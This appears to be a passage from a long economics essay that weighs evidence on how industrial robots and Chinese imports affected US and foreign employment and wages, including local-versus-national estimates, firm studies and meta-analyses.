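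They also dropped the ten most exposed zones, seven of them in Michigan, and the loss per robot rose to 0.57 points. This suggests that each robot did less damage where there were already many. Sequeira (2020) re-estimated the effects for the same period and came to a similar view, finding that they turn positive above a certain level of robot use. But the ten zones are also where the car industry matters most, so it is hard to separate an effect of having many robots from something peculiar to Detroit.

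Car towns also faced tougher foreign competition. The results stay about the same when Acemoglu and Restrepo control for Mexican imports, offshoring and exports from Germany, Japan and South Korea, but no set of controls can cover everything that happened to American carmakers in these years. I still find the losses from robots outside carmaking more convincing than those from robots in carmaking, even though they are less precisely measured.

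### Robots and the machines that came with them

Factories that install robots often make other changes at the same time. In 2017 Acemoglu and Restrepo wrote that their estimates might therefore reflect robots together with other technology, such as digital monitoring. Robot counts also leave out single-purpose machines, such as those that load parts or store goods in automated warehouses, though these may replace people in the same way.

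If such machines spread alongside robots, the estimated loss per robot is too high, because uncounted machines caused some of the loss. The estimate for the towns could still be right, but it would measure the effect of automation in robot-using factories, not of robots alone.

Other kinds of investment look different in the data. Acemoglu and Restrepo built similar measures for growth in all capital, in computers and in industry output. None of these reduced employment or pay, and some seem to have raised them. Including these measures barely changed the estimates for robots.

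Changes within industries are also consistent with robots displacing workers. An industry's total pay fell by about 6% relative to other industries when it added seven robots per thousand workers, the average rise in manufacturing. Industries that adopted more robots also produced more. If falling demand had caused both the robot adoption and the job losses, output should have fallen too.

Other investment was harmless, which makes it hard to blame machines in general for the weak job market after 2000. Mishel and Bivens conclude that automation in the broad sense does not explain recent trends in jobs and pay. The economics blogger Noah Smith calls their rebuttal convincing in *American workers need lots and lots of robots*, published on Noahpinion. Acemoglu and Restrepo would answer that most investment doesn't take over workers' tasks, so its harmlessness is little evidence about the kind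 that does. Both positions are compatible with the local results, and under both, robots are a real but narrow cause of job losses.

### The quality of the robot counts

Researchers infer each American commuting zone's share of robots from its mix of industries, because nobody has counted robots by zone. The national totals for each industry come from the International Federation of Robotics, the robot industry's trade body, which surveys robot suppliers every year.

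These totals have several gaps:

- The federation could not assign about 30% of robots to an industry, though this share fell over time. Acemoglu and Restrepo spread those robots across industries in proportion to the rest.
- It has figures for American industries only from 2004. They take the change from 2004 to 2007 and scale it up to 14 years, so three years of data stand in for the whole period.
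- Until 2010 it combined the United States with Canada and Mexico. The United States had over 90% of the robots in the region.

The weakness in the American data is less serious than it looks because the estimates use variation from the European figures, which go back to 1993. When Acemoglu and Restrepo instead worked back from the known national total, they found an employment effect of 0.40 points, almost the same as before.

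They also checked the formula against the locations of integrators, the companies that install and program robots. Two geographers had collected these locations from the web. Exposed zones had more integrators, which is indirect evidence that the formula assigns robots to roughly the right places.

### After 2007

When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended their comparison to 2014, they found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the employment rate by 0.25 percentage points, down from 0.39, and lowered pay by 1.13%, up from 0.77%. They suggest that wages kept falling in exposed places and that employers there hired some people back as labour got cheaper. Towns exposed to Chinese imports also recovered their jobs before their pay, but the new jobs went mainly to people other than those who had lost work.

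In a later study, *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs*, Chung and Lee (2023) looked at five-year intervals between 2005 and 2016 across the same 722 zones. They found that robots reduced local employment and pay in the earlier intervals and raised them in the later ones. They trace the reversal mainly to the car industry.

Altindag and colleagues find the same shift when they estimate the effect of one more robot per thousand workers on the employment rate in 557 zones.

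| Period | Effect on employment rate (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–07 | −0.19 | 0.04 |
| 2007–10 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2010–13 | +0.14 | 0.03 |
| 2013–16 | +0.20 | 0.04 |
| Whole period, 2004–16 | +0.10 | 0.06 |

In every row, exposure is the growth in robots over the whole period, so the table shows how employment changed in robot-heavy places, not the effect of the robots installed in each three-year period. The two studies also overlap heavily in their years, robot counts and dependence on carmaking, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

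The obvious explanation is the car industry's recovery. Car sales collapsed in the Great Recession and then rebounded, so towns that make cars would have gained jobs after 2010 with or without robots. The timing doesn't fit perfectly, because the effect for 2007 to 2010 should then be strongly negative, but it is close to zero. Altindag and colleagues allow for changes in car employment only in their estimates for disability benefit applications, so the question is still open for employment.

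Robots may also have helped the places that used them win business from other places. Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun (2025), in *Robots and Work*, found that employment grew in American plants that adopted robots after 2010 and shrank in comparable plants that did not. Jobs that one town gained this way could have been lost in another, and comparing zones would not show the net effect.

ITIF's *Each industrial robot installed in recent years created between 13 and 16 jobs* (2023) converts Chung and Lee's result into a count of jobs per robot. The count is hard to believe as a national figure, because at that rate 100,000 new robots would have created 1.3 to 1.6 million jobs, at least as many as all American factories added between 2010 and 2019. Both this count and the six jobs lost per robot in the earlier period are relative effects, so it would be inconsistent to treat only one of them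 as a national figure.

The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, was gloomier about the same recovery. Its researchers argue that the long expansion hid the harm robots did to young, less educated workers in the Midwest, and that there would have been many more jobs, especially for young minority workers, if employers had relied less on robots. This can be true even if employment rose in the places with the most robots, because it might have risen more with fewer of them.

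Acemoglu and Restrepo found that people in exposed zones drew more retirement and disability benefits. But Altindag and colleagues later found that between 2004 and 2016 each extra robot per thousand workers reduced applications for disability insurance by about 8 per 100,000 working-age residents, with the largest fall among people aged 55 to 64. Robots may have taken over some of the work that injures people, or older workers may have kept their jobs longer. The fall appears only in comparisons that run to 2015 or later, by which time the job market was much stronger.

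I think the evidence supports local losses from robots before the Great Recession but not continued job losses after it. The evidence is weaker on why the effect changed. Robots may have become better for workers, or car towns may simply have been recovering.

### Automation and wage inequality

Industrial robots are only a small part of automation. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo tried to measure how automation as a whole affected pay gaps between groups of workers from 1980 to 2016.

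They sorted workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and place of birth, and estimated how much of each group's work machines had taken over:

$$\text{task displacement} = \sum_{\text{industries}} \text{share of the group's pay} \times \text{relative routineness} \times \text{automation-related fall in labour's share}$$

Relative routineness is how often members of the group do routine work compared with the average worker in the same industry. Suppose a group earns 40% of its pay in carmaking, does routine work there 1.5 times as often as the average car worker, and earns the rest in industries that did not automate. If automation cut labour's share of carmaking income by 20%, the group's task displacement is $0.4 \times 1.5 \times 20\% = 12\%$. Task displacement for a group of lawyers would be close to zero.

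Wages grew much more slowly in groups with more displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that displacement accounts for 50% to 70% of the changes in pay between groups over the period. The link holds when they allow for the decline of unions and the growing market power of large firms.

The main weakness, as in *Automation and New Tasks*, is that Acemoglu and Restrepo infer much of the automation from the fall in labour's share, which weaker unions could also cause. Controlling for union membership captures only part of workers' bargaining power. Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, blame slow wage growth on policy decisions that tilted power towards employers, and say technology played little part. Their dispute with Acemoglu and Restrepo is partly about how much to attribute to automation and how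 much to policy, since both changed over the same period. The threat of automation also strengthens employers when they bargain over pay.

The 50% to 70% figure covers only gaps between groups, so it leaves out inequality among people of the same age, sex, race, birthplace and education, which includes much of the rise in pay at the very top. Like the comparison of towns, it measures relative changes, in this case how each group's pay changed compared with other groups'. It also covers 36 years, 20 of them before the outsourcing scare, so it isn't an estimate of automation's effect on pay between 2000 and 2019.

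It is hard to explain ordinary workers' pay in the late 2010s by machines alone. The number of robots per industrial worker rose by about 70% between 2014 and 2020, but nearly all the growth in the 10th-percentile wage between 2000 and 2019 came after 2014. Most low-paid Americans don't work near an industrial robot, so robots could do little to hold down their pay directly, and low unemployment was pushing wages up.

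## Industrial robots in other countries and inside firms

Outside the United States, most studies have not found that industrial robots reduced total employment. In Germany they seem to have shifted work from factories to services, and in Japan employment grew in the industries where robots became cheaper. Firms that buy robots usually hire more people, partly because they take customers from competitors. In reviews that pool these results, the average effect is close to zero, but it is worse for the United States.

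### Seventeen rich countries

The economists Graetz and Michaels compared 14 industries in 17 rich countries from 1993 to 2007, nearly the same years as the main American study. They estimate that robots accounted for about a sixth of productivity growth and more than a tenth of economic growth. Robots did not seem to reduce total employment, although there was some evidence that low-skilled workers and, to a lesser extent, middle-skilled workers lost jobs.

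This conflicts with the American results less than it appears to. Graetz and Michaels compared the industries that installed robots, while about two-thirds of the American job losses were in construction, shops and services near the factories. Comparing industries misses job losses such as those at a restaurant that closes because a car plant has cut staff.

The productivity gains may also have been smaller than Graetz and Michaels estimated. Schneider (2024), in *Do robots boost productivity*, describes two follow-up studies. When Bekhtiar and co-authors kept only manufacturing and mining, where firms make significant use of robots, the estimated effect on productivity halved, probably because the original comparison also picked up other differences between factories and the rest of the economy. Almeida and Sequeira extended the data to 2017 and found much weaker gains after 2008. Smaller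 savings would mean a weaker productivity effect, and so fewer new jobs.

### Germany

Germany had 7.6 robots per thousand workers in 2014, compared with 1.6 in the United States, yet about a quarter of German workers were still in manufacturing, compared with less than 9% of American workers. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) applied Acemoglu and Restrepo's method to 402 German areas from 1994 to 2014 in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, using robot adoption in seven other European countries as their instrument.

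For each extra robot, an area lost 1.7 factory jobs and gained 2.0 other jobs, so total employment barely changed. These estimates are imprecise. When the standard errors account for areas sharing the same industries, the factory loss is only 1.6 times its standard error. The total effect could be anywhere from a loss of about two jobs per robot to a gain of two and a half. Still, exposed American areas lost six jobs per robot relative to other areas, which is well outside that range.

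Dauth and colleagues describe the German displacement effect as about half the size of the American one. Measured in jobs per robot, the factory losses look closer, at 1.7 against about two. The difference is larger outside the factories, where American areas lost about four jobs per robot and German areas gained two.

Most of the German gain was in business services, which firms supply to other firms, such as IT, cleaning and security. Hotels, restaurants and hairdressers gained very little. Some of these jobs may not have been new, because German companies were also contracting out more of their work. If a carmaker hands its cleaning to a contractor, the statistics show factory jobs lost and service jobs gained, although the same people may be doing the work. Dauth and colleagues think automation may have encouraged contracting out. If so, the estimates overstate both the factory jobs lost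 and the service jobs gained, but the total is unaffected.

People who already had factory jobs in 1994 account for about a sixth of the fall in German factory employment. The rest came from reduced hiring, and just over half of the total fall came from hiring fewer young people who entered the labour market after 1994. American towns exposed to Chinese imports followed a similar pattern. Young Germans in robot-heavy areas started their careers in services instead. More of them went to university and fewer did apprenticeships, so they may not have ended up worse off.

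Robots made existing factory workers more likely to still work at the same plant 20 years later. Three-quarters of this effect came from workers who had moved to a different occupation there, typically one with better pay and less routine work. Workers who had to leave for another plant or industry lost a good deal of income and did not easily recover it. Average earnings hardly changed because the gains of those who stayed roughly offset the losses of those who left.

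The first version of the study, *German Robots* (2017), estimated a loss of two factory jobs per robot. That amounted to about 275,000 jobs over the 20 years, or 23% of the decline in German manufacturing employment. It also suggested that workers had accepted lower pay in return for job security. The 2021 article gives much less support to that idea because it finds little effect on average earnings.

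### Japan

Japanese factories have used robots on a large scale for longer than those of any other big economy. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022), in *Robots and Employment*, calculated robot prices from shipment records for 1978 to 2017, which list the number and value of robots by industry and task. Welding robots became much cheaper, which mostly helped makers of cars and other transport equipment. Assembly robots fell less in price, so electronics firms, their main users, saved less. Adachi and colleagues gave each industry a robot price based on its early mix of tasks and compared how employment changed.

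A 1% fall in the price of robots increased the number of robots by 1.54% and employment by 0.44%. Adachi and colleagues conclude that cheaper production increased sales enough to outweigh the displacement of workers. In the earlier chair example, this happens when the elasticity of demand is above 1, which is more plausible for an industry that can sell worldwide.

Robots were a small part of production costs, so a 1% price cut by itself could hardly have raised employment that much. Adachi and colleagues treat falling prices as a sign that robots were also becoming able to do more tasks, and their estimate covers both changes. They got similar results when they left out carmakers and electrical firms, whose large orders might have affected robot prices, and when they used export prices instead.

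They also compared local areas, as the American and German studies did. One more robot per thousand workers raised employment by 2.2%, compared with a fall of 1.6% in the United States on the same measure. That would mean each robot created 22 jobs (2.2% of a thousand workers), which is hard to believe. Areas that installed robots were probably also growing for other reasons or drawing workers from elsewhere, so the direction of the Japanese result is more credible than its size.

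### How a firm can grow while its market shrinks

Suppose one chair maker has 100 workers, its rivals have 200, and each worker makes 10 chairs a week. The first firm installs robots and now needs 8 workers instead of 10 to make 100 chairs a week. It cuts its price and sells 375 more chairs a week. Of those, 255 go to new buyers and 120 go to people who would have bought from a rival.

| | Before | After | Change |
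|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs from the firm with robots | 1,000 | 1,375 | +375 |
| Workers at the firm with robots | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Chairs from rivals | 2,000 | 1,880 | −120 |
| Workers at rivals | 200 | 188 | −12 |
| All chairs | 3,000 | 3,255 | +255 |
| All workers | 300 | 298 | −2 |

Suppose a firm with 100 workers adopts robots and hires 10 more, while its rivals, with 200 workers, lose sales to it and lay off 12. Economists call this shift in sales business stealing. The market loses 2 jobs, but employment rises 10% at the firm with robots and falls 6% at its rivals. Researchers who compare the two could count the rivals' losses as a benefit of robots and conclude that robots raise employment by 16%.

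The rivals' location also matters. If they are in another region, a study of local areas would find that the region with robots gained 10 jobs. If they are abroad, the whole country gains 10.

Studies of firms in three countries fit this example. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) followed about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers each year. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found 598 robot buyers among 55,390 French manufacturers. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) linked Dutch firms' robot imports to their employees' tax records.

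| | Spain, 1990–2016 | France, 2010–15 | Netherlands, 2009–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of firms that bought robots | +20% to 25% within four years | +20% | +15% |
| Their employment | +10% | +10.9% (hours worked) | +4% |
| Share of their output or income paid to workers | −5 to −7 points | −4.3 points | −5 points |
| Employment at rivals | −10% when firms with robots make half of industry sales | −2.5% for every 10-point rise in competitors' robot adoption | Lower |

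Job losses at firms competing with robot adopters are similar in Spain and France. If the Spanish effect is linear, these competitors lose 2% of their jobs for every 10-percentage-point increase in robot adopters' share of sales.

Researchers added up the gains and losses for the whole industry only in France. Robot buyers were 1% of French manufacturers but had 20% of the jobs. When Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo gave large firms more weight and allowed for competition, employment at the buyers grew by only 3.5%. Because the buyers had a fifth of the jobs, their growth added 0.7% to industry employment. Rivals' losses subtracted 3.9%, leaving a net loss of 3.2%.

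The 3.2% figure is rough because the estimated loss among rivals is only a little over twice its standard error. The figure also leaves out jobs that cheaper goods make possible in other industries. The Spanish results suggest that gains and losses were closer to balancing. If firms with robots had half of an industry's workers as well as half its sales, a 10% gain in their employment would cancel a 10% loss at the other firms.

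Comparing firms is also difficult because successful firms are more likely to buy robots. In France, 13% of the top 1% of firms by sales bought robots, but almost none of the smallest fifth did. Koch and colleagues reduced this problem by giving more weight to firms without robots that had resembled the buyers beforehand. Such adjustments can't account for managers who buy robots because they expect a large order, so even the estimated gains at firms that bought robots may be too high.

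Growth at a firm does not protect everyone who works there. In the Dutch data, pay fell by 5.4% for workers whose tasks robots can do and rose by 3.4% for others. Much of this reflects who worked at these firms, which employed people with higher earning potential even before they bought robots. Comparing the same workers before and after shows a 1% fall for the first group and a 1.5% rise for the second. Workers in exposed jobs also became less likely to stay employed.

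### What happens when researchers pool the studies

Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2025), in *Robots vs. Workers*, combined 644 estimates of robots' effect on employment from 33 studies and 195 estimates of their effect on wages from 19 of those studies. They conclude that the overall effect on both is minimal, though the results were worse for the United States, manufacturing and middle-skilled jobs.

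The studies measure robots and jobs in different units, so the 2024 working paper first converts every estimate into a partial correlation:

$$r = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + df}}$$

Here $t$ is the estimate divided by its standard error, and $df$ is roughly the number of observations. The result is between −1 and 1. The simple average for employment is −0.02.

That average could be misleading if researchers and journals prefer some results to others, which is called publication bias. If robots had no effect on wages and 200 teams tested for an effect, about five teams would find a statistically significant fall by chance, by the usual standard, and another five a significant rise. If journals expected wages to fall and published only the five studies that found a fall, every published study would show robots cutting pay.

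To test for this, Guarascio and colleagues fit the line

$$r = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{standard error}$$

Without publication bias, imprecise studies should scatter evenly around precise ones, and $\beta_1$ should be about zero. If researchers report imprecise results mainly when they are negative, $\beta_1$ is negative. The coefficient $\beta_0$ is the effect that a perfectly precise study would find. The test showed no clear sign of bias for employment, and the corrected average was between −0.01 and +0.02, depending on the method. For wages, most versions of the test found too many negative results, and the corrected effect was still tiny.

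Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2025), in *Robots and wages*, collected 2,468 wage estimates from 55 papers and also found an average close to zero. They found little publication bias overall, but found that researchers who study the United States tend to select negative results.

These averages are less reassuring than they look, partly because $r$ depends on sample size. An estimate twice its standard error gives an $r$ of 0.075 in a study of 700 local areas, but only 0.002 in a study of 900,000 workers. Two of the pooled studies had samples of about 900,000, so their $r$ values were bound to be close to zero, and the methods that favour precise estimates give these studies the most weight. Guarascio and colleagues treat an $r$ below 0.3 as less than a small effect. With 700 areas, reaching 0.3 would take an estimate more than eight times its standard error. The estimated loss of American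 factory jobs to Chinese imports is a little over six times its standard error, so it would count as negligible.

The pooled studies also measure different effects. In the chair example, robots change employment by +10% at the firm that bought them, −6% at its rivals and −0.7% in the whole market. The average of the three is +1.1%, which is wrong for all of them and has the wrong sign for the market. In real French data, Philippe Aghion and his co-authors found that firms that invested in automation hired more people, but that regions with more robots lost jobs.

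The 644 estimates are not independent either. Each study contributed about 20 on average, and many used the same method and robot counts.

Schneider, who also worked on the wage review, pooled 1,813 estimates of the effect of robots on productivity from 81 studies. Unlike in the wage review, the bias was towards positive results, and correcting for it left at best a marginal gain. Schneider also works for VDMA, the association of German machinery makers, so the finding goes against the employer's interest. A marginal gain is hard to reconcile with firms whose output rose by 15% to 25%, unless they took much of that growth from rivals.

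### Why the American result is worse

In the pooled data, $r$ is about 0.09 lower in studies of the United States than in otherwise similar studies of the European Union. In a study of 700 areas, that difference is more than two standard errors.

**Exports.** In the chair example, a country gains jobs if the rivals are abroad. Germany and Japan both export many cars, and German service jobs grew mainly in areas where carmakers installed robots. In Spain, only exporters became more productive after buying robots. *Productive Robots and Industrial Employment* reports that countries with stronger systems of innovation replace less labour with robots, partly because they can sell more abroad.

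Extra exports are probably part of the answer, but they cannot be a general defence of robots, because they take sales from other countries. They also don't explain why American towns exposed to robots lost jobs. Artuc and co-authors found that American robots reduced employment in parts of Mexico, so American factories seem to have won business from abroad too.

**Worker protection.** Dauth and colleagues compared German areas with low and high union membership. In the low-membership areas, robots reduced factory employment about three times as much and did half as much to keep existing workers at their plants. But the two groups' margins of error overlap widely, and strongly unionised areas may differ in other ways. German firms also have works councils, elected bodies of employees that can negotiate alternatives to mass layoffs.

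Job protection better explains which German workers lost out than what happened to total employment. It helped people who already had factory jobs, while young people found fewer openings. It does not explain why German services grew.

Employers adopted robots fastest in countries with ageing populations and too few workers. When a robot takes over from a retiring welder whom the firm could not have replaced, nobody loses a job. Benmelech and Zator argue that German firms bought robots largely because they were short of workers, and found that the buyers expanded. They also found a small negative effect on employment across the industries and regions most exposed to automation, so shortages don't explain everything. The shortage explanation fits Japan and Germany better than American car towns, where most people who lost work stopped looking for it.

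Robots also created jobs for the people who made them. Of the 20 largest robot makers in 2017, five were originally German and only one was American. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, cites domestic robot production as something that sets Japan apart. Robot makers employ a small share of a national workforce, so these jobs can explain only a little of the gap.

If researchers who study the United States selectively publish negative results, the true American effect is smaller than the literature implies. But the evidence for this concerns wages, and Guarascio and colleagues found no clear bias in the employment results. They did find that studies with more citations tend to report worse effects on employment, so the best-known estimates may be more negative than the typical one.

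The best-known American estimates stop in 2007. Later ones from Altindag and colleagues show no overall loss, which is close to the German result. But *German Robots* found that the effects in Germany became slightly worse for workers over time, while the American ones improved. Part of the difference between the two countries may therefore come from what happened to American carmakers before 2007, rather than from anything permanent about how American employers use robots.

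## From local losses to a national total

Chinese imports and industrial robots together probably left the United States with between 1 and 2.5 million fewer people in work in 2019 than it would otherwise have had. Payrolls still grew by 18.9 million jobs between 2000 and 2019, reaching a record despite that loss. The range is wide because comparing towns is not enough to produce a national figure, and economists disagree about what else the estimate should include.

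### Why the gap between two towns is not the national loss

Suppose Chinese imports eliminate 5 jobs in a furniture town. Furniture is now cheaper everywhere, and people spend part of what they save in a university town, which gains 3 jobs. The country has lost 2 jobs on net. But an economist who uses the university town to estimate what would have happened without imports will find a gap of 8 jobs between the towns and conclude that imports destroyed 8.

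To see where the mistake comes from, write the effect of imports on jobs in town $i$ as

$$\Delta L_i = a + b\,x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 for the furniture town and 0 for the university town, $b$ is the extra effect of being exposed, and $a$ is the effect that both towns share. The national effect is $2a + b$. The comparison gives $b = -8$, whatever $a$ happens to be:

| Shared effect $a$ | Furniture town | University town | Gap between them | National change |
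|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | −3 | +5 | 8 | +2 |
| +3 | −5 | +3 | 8 | −2 |
| 0 | −8 | 0 | 8 | −8 |
| −1 | −9 | −1 | 8 | −10 |

The university town's own job count isn't enough to work out $a$ either, because the count also changes with recessions, population growth and anything else that happens in those years.

Cheaper goods and interest-rate cuts make $a$ larger. Other forces make it smaller. For example, the furniture town may buy less timber from a third town, and its laid-off workers may take fewer holidays in a fourth. Even a small $a$ matters because the country has a little over 200 million people of working age. If imports raised employment by half a percentage point in every commuting zone, the country would gain about a million jobs, but the gap between zones would not change.

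Some researchers decline to give a national total for this reason. Justin Pierce and Peter Schott compared American industries before and after 2001, when the United States stopped threatening to raise its tariffs on Chinese goods. Employment fell more in the industries that the threat had protected most. But according to Abraham and Kearney, Pierce and Schott acknowledge that their method cannot show what happened to American employment as a whole.

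### How six jobs per robot become 3.3

Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate $a$ from a model to get from the local loss to the national one. They estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers a zone's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points relative to a zone without robots. Because there are roughly 1,650 adults for every 1,000 workers, that means a little over six fewer people employed per robot. Their national estimate is 0.20 points, or about 3.3 fewer people per robot.

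The 0.19-point difference is the gain for every zone in the model, including those with no robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo trace it to two sources. Robots make cars and other traded goods cheaper, so a family in Orlando has more left to spend in Orlando. Profits from robots also go to owners across the country, who spend part of them where they live.

Comparing zones cannot confirm the national estimate of 0.19 points, because it depends on assumptions about how much money a robot saves, how readily buyers switch between goods from different places, and how many more people take a job when pay rises. By using different assumptions in the 2017 and 2020 versions of their study, Acemoglu and Restrepo got national estimates between 3 and 5.6 jobs lost per robot from nearly identical local evidence.

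At 3.3 jobs per robot the total is modest. Brown puts it at about 400,000 jobs, which corresponds to roughly 120,000 robots.

### Where the 2.4 million figure comes from

The most widely used estimate for imports comes from Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016), in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s*. They divide the national effect of Chinese competition into four parts:

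$$\text{national effect} = \text{direct losses} + \text{losses at suppliers} + \text{shift to other industries} + \text{change in spending}$$

The shift to other industries should raise national employment, as laid-off workers find jobs elsewhere. The change in spending probably lowers it, because people who lose their pay buy less.

They estimate the direct and supplier losses by comparing 392 manufacturing industries and 87 others. They ask how many more people would have had jobs in 2011 if China's share of each American market had stopped growing in 1999, and they attribute only 56% of the growth in imports to changes in China. Suppliers matter a lot. For example, iron ore mines sell 83% of their output to manufacturers, mainly steel mills, so the mines lose sales when the mills lose orders.

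| What the estimate covers | Jobs lost, 1999–2011 |
|---|---|
| Factories that compete directly with Chinese goods | 560,000 |
| Those factories and their immediate suppliers | 1.58 million |
| Those factories, their suppliers, their suppliers' suppliers and so on | 1.98 million |
| The same, comparing factories only with others in the same broad branch of manufacturing | 1.27 million |
| All employers, from a comparison of commuting zones | 2.37 million |

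For the last row they went back to commuting zones, so that they could also see whether other local employers hired the people whom factories laid off. The average zone's exposure to Chinese imports, measured as a share of the market for its products, rose by 1.21 percentage points. Each point lowered the employment rate by 1.70 points. Counting only the 56% that they attribute to China gives

$$0.56 \times 1.21 \times 1.70 = 1.15 \text{ points}$$

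That is about 2.4 million people. The calculation sets $a$ to zero because it assumes that a zone with no exposure neither gained nor lost.

Acemoglu and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound, mainly because lost spending also spreads across the country, which would make $a$ negative. They say cheaper imports could instead raise spending, but consider this effect minor. Abraham and Kearney warn that it could make the 2.37 million estimate too high. It is hard to see why cheaper goods should matter so much when robots produce them and so little when China does, which is why the estimate should not be called a lower bound.

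The estimate is also imprecise. The loss in exposed industries is about seven times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The effect on local employers outside those industries is close to zero, but its margin of error runs from a gain of 1.5 million jobs to a further loss of 1.5 million. For all employers together, the margin of error runs from a loss of about 0.2 million jobs to a loss of 4.5 million.

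### Factory jobs and all jobs

Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro avoid the problem of the missing $a$ by modelling the whole economy at once. Their model has 38 countries, 50 states and 22 sectors, and it treats each sector in each state as a separate labour market. Goods are costly to ship, and workers find it hard to move. They run the model with and without China's growth and compare the results.

*Trade and Labor Market Dynamics* (Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro, 2019) finds that trade with China eliminated about 550,000 American factory jobs, or 16% of the decline between 2000 and 2007, and that the country as a whole gained from the trade. An earlier version, *The Impact of Trade on Labor Market Dynamics* (2015), had put the loss at about 1 million. The national total is therefore still uncertain in a whole-economy model, but the uncertainty lies in the model's settings, where readers are less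 likely to notice it.

Their result looks like a flat contradiction of the 2.4 million, but the two numbers count different things. A machinist who leaves a closed plant for a hospital counts as one lost factory job, although total employment hasn't changed. For factory jobs alone the estimates are fairly close:

| Estimate | Factory jobs lost to Chinese imports | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Caliendo and colleagues, final version | 0.55 million | 2000–07 |
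| Acemoglu and colleagues, direct competition only | 0.56 million | 1999–2011 |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, with suppliers | 0.99 million | 1999–2011 |

Equitable Growth (2025), a research organisation that studies inequality, gives a higher estimate of 1.5 to 2 million jobs lost to China in 2000–07. It also says that China accounts for about a quarter of the decline in those years. These claims conflict, because a quarter of the 3.4 million factory jobs lost is about 0.85 million. The smaller figure is closer to the other estimates.

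By every estimate in the table, most of the factory jobs lost after 2000 would have been lost even without Chinese import competition. The main disagreement is over jobs outside manufacturing, at suppliers, shops and other firms that lost business. These would have to make up more than half of the 2.37 million, and the evidence for them is the weakest.

### Exports and cheaper parts

American exports also grew during these years. Acemoglu and colleagues leave them out, partly because imports from China were about five times as large as American factory exports to China, and partly because their method cannot isolate changes in exports. Robert Feenstra and co-authors counted American exports to every country and found that the jobs these exports created offset much of the job loss from Chinese imports.

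That is a fair answer to what trade as a whole did to American employment, but a weaker one to the question about China. Boeing would have sold aircraft to Europe whether or not Americans bought Chinese furniture, so only exports that Chinese growth made possible should count as an offset. Acemoglu and colleagues also suggest that the growing trade deficit delayed the hiring that would normally have followed in other exporting industries.

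Cheaper parts offset the losses more directly, as in the example of the Japanese chair maker that buys Chinese legs. Zhi Wang, Shang-Jin Wei, Xinding Yu and Kunfu Zhu included this effect in a comparison of local labour markets and estimated that trade with China raised American employment overall, mostly through firms outside manufacturing that use Chinese inputs.

Other studies don't find the same gain. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the effect on firms that buy from industries exposed to Chinese competition, but their estimates were imprecise and changed sign from one version to the next. Kiyota and co-authors found such gains in Germany and Japan but none in the United States. The result also depends on estimates of which American industries use which imported parts, because no one records that directly. A national total should take the possible offset into account without assuming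 that it cancels the whole loss.

### Abraham and Kearney's ranking of causes

Abraham and Kearney compared imports and robots with other explanations for the fall in the employment rate between 1999 and 2018. Where they found a credible estimate of a cause's effect, they multiplied it by how much the cause had changed.

| Cause | Reduction in the employment rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Chinese imports | 0.92 |
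| Industrial robots | 0.43 |
| Growth in disability benefits | 0.17 |
| More people with prison records | 0.12 |
| Higher minimum wages | 0.10 |

They judged that immigration, food stamps and the expansion of public health insurance had almost no effect. They thought the evidence on several other factors, including childcare, opioids and better video games, was too weak to give a number. Computers don't appear in the ranking because the best study they found, also by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, showed no overall effect on employment. Places with many routine jobs lost clerical and production work but gained other jobs, although women's employment there fell.

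Falling employment among people under 55 lowered the overall employment rate by 2.7 points. Imports and robots together account for 1.35 points, half that amount, though this figure also includes the effect on older workers. Abraham and Kearney urge readers to trust the order of the causes more than the exact numbers.

The figure for robots needs correcting. The number of robots in the United States grew from 79,959 in 1999 to 279,683 in 2018, an increase of 199,724. Abraham and Kearney multiplied this by 5.6 jobs per robot, the figure from the 2017 working paper. The published article has 3.3:

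$$199{,}724 \times 5.6 = 1.12 \text{ million} \qquad\qquad 199{,}724 \times 3.3 = 0.66 \text{ million}$$

The correction cuts the effect of robots from 0.43 points to about 0.26. Robots still rank second, but their lead over disability benefits shrinks to about a tenth of a point.

Even 0.66 million may be too high, because it comes from applying an estimate for 1990 to 2007 to robots installed as late as 2018. Later studies found no job losses from robots after 2010. The number of robots per thousand workers rose from 0.7 in 2000 to 1.4 in the late 2000s, an increase of about 100,000 robots. If only those robots reduced employment, the total loss is roughly 330,000 jobs.

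Abraham and Kearney were more careful about imports than about robots. An earlier version of the ranking in *The secular decline in US employment over the past two decades* attributed 2.65 million lost jobs to Chinese imports by 2016. Scaling that estimate up with imports to 2018 would have given 3.1 million. They stopped scaling it up after Nicholas Bloom and co-authors found sizeable net losses from 2000 to 2007 but none from 2007 to 2015, which left the 2.37 million for 1999 to 2011. Had they treated robots the same way, their total for robots would have been much lower.

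### Interest rates, the housing boom and the slump

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, can offset job losses by cutting interest rates. Cheaper borrowing leads people in every town to build houses and buy cars, so its effect is part of $a$. The Fed cut its main rate from 6.5% at the end of 2000 to 1% by mid-2003, as Chinese imports were accelerating. It was responding to a recession rather than to imports, but weaker employment for any reason makes a central bank more willing to cut rates.

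If the Fed could always restore full employment, imports and robots would change which jobs people do but not how many people work. That argument is strong over a decade or two, but the Fed judges how much help the economy needs largely from unemployment and inflation, and the unemployment rate doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work. By 2007 unemployment was low, so the Fed had little reason to do more, even though prime-age employment had not recovered.

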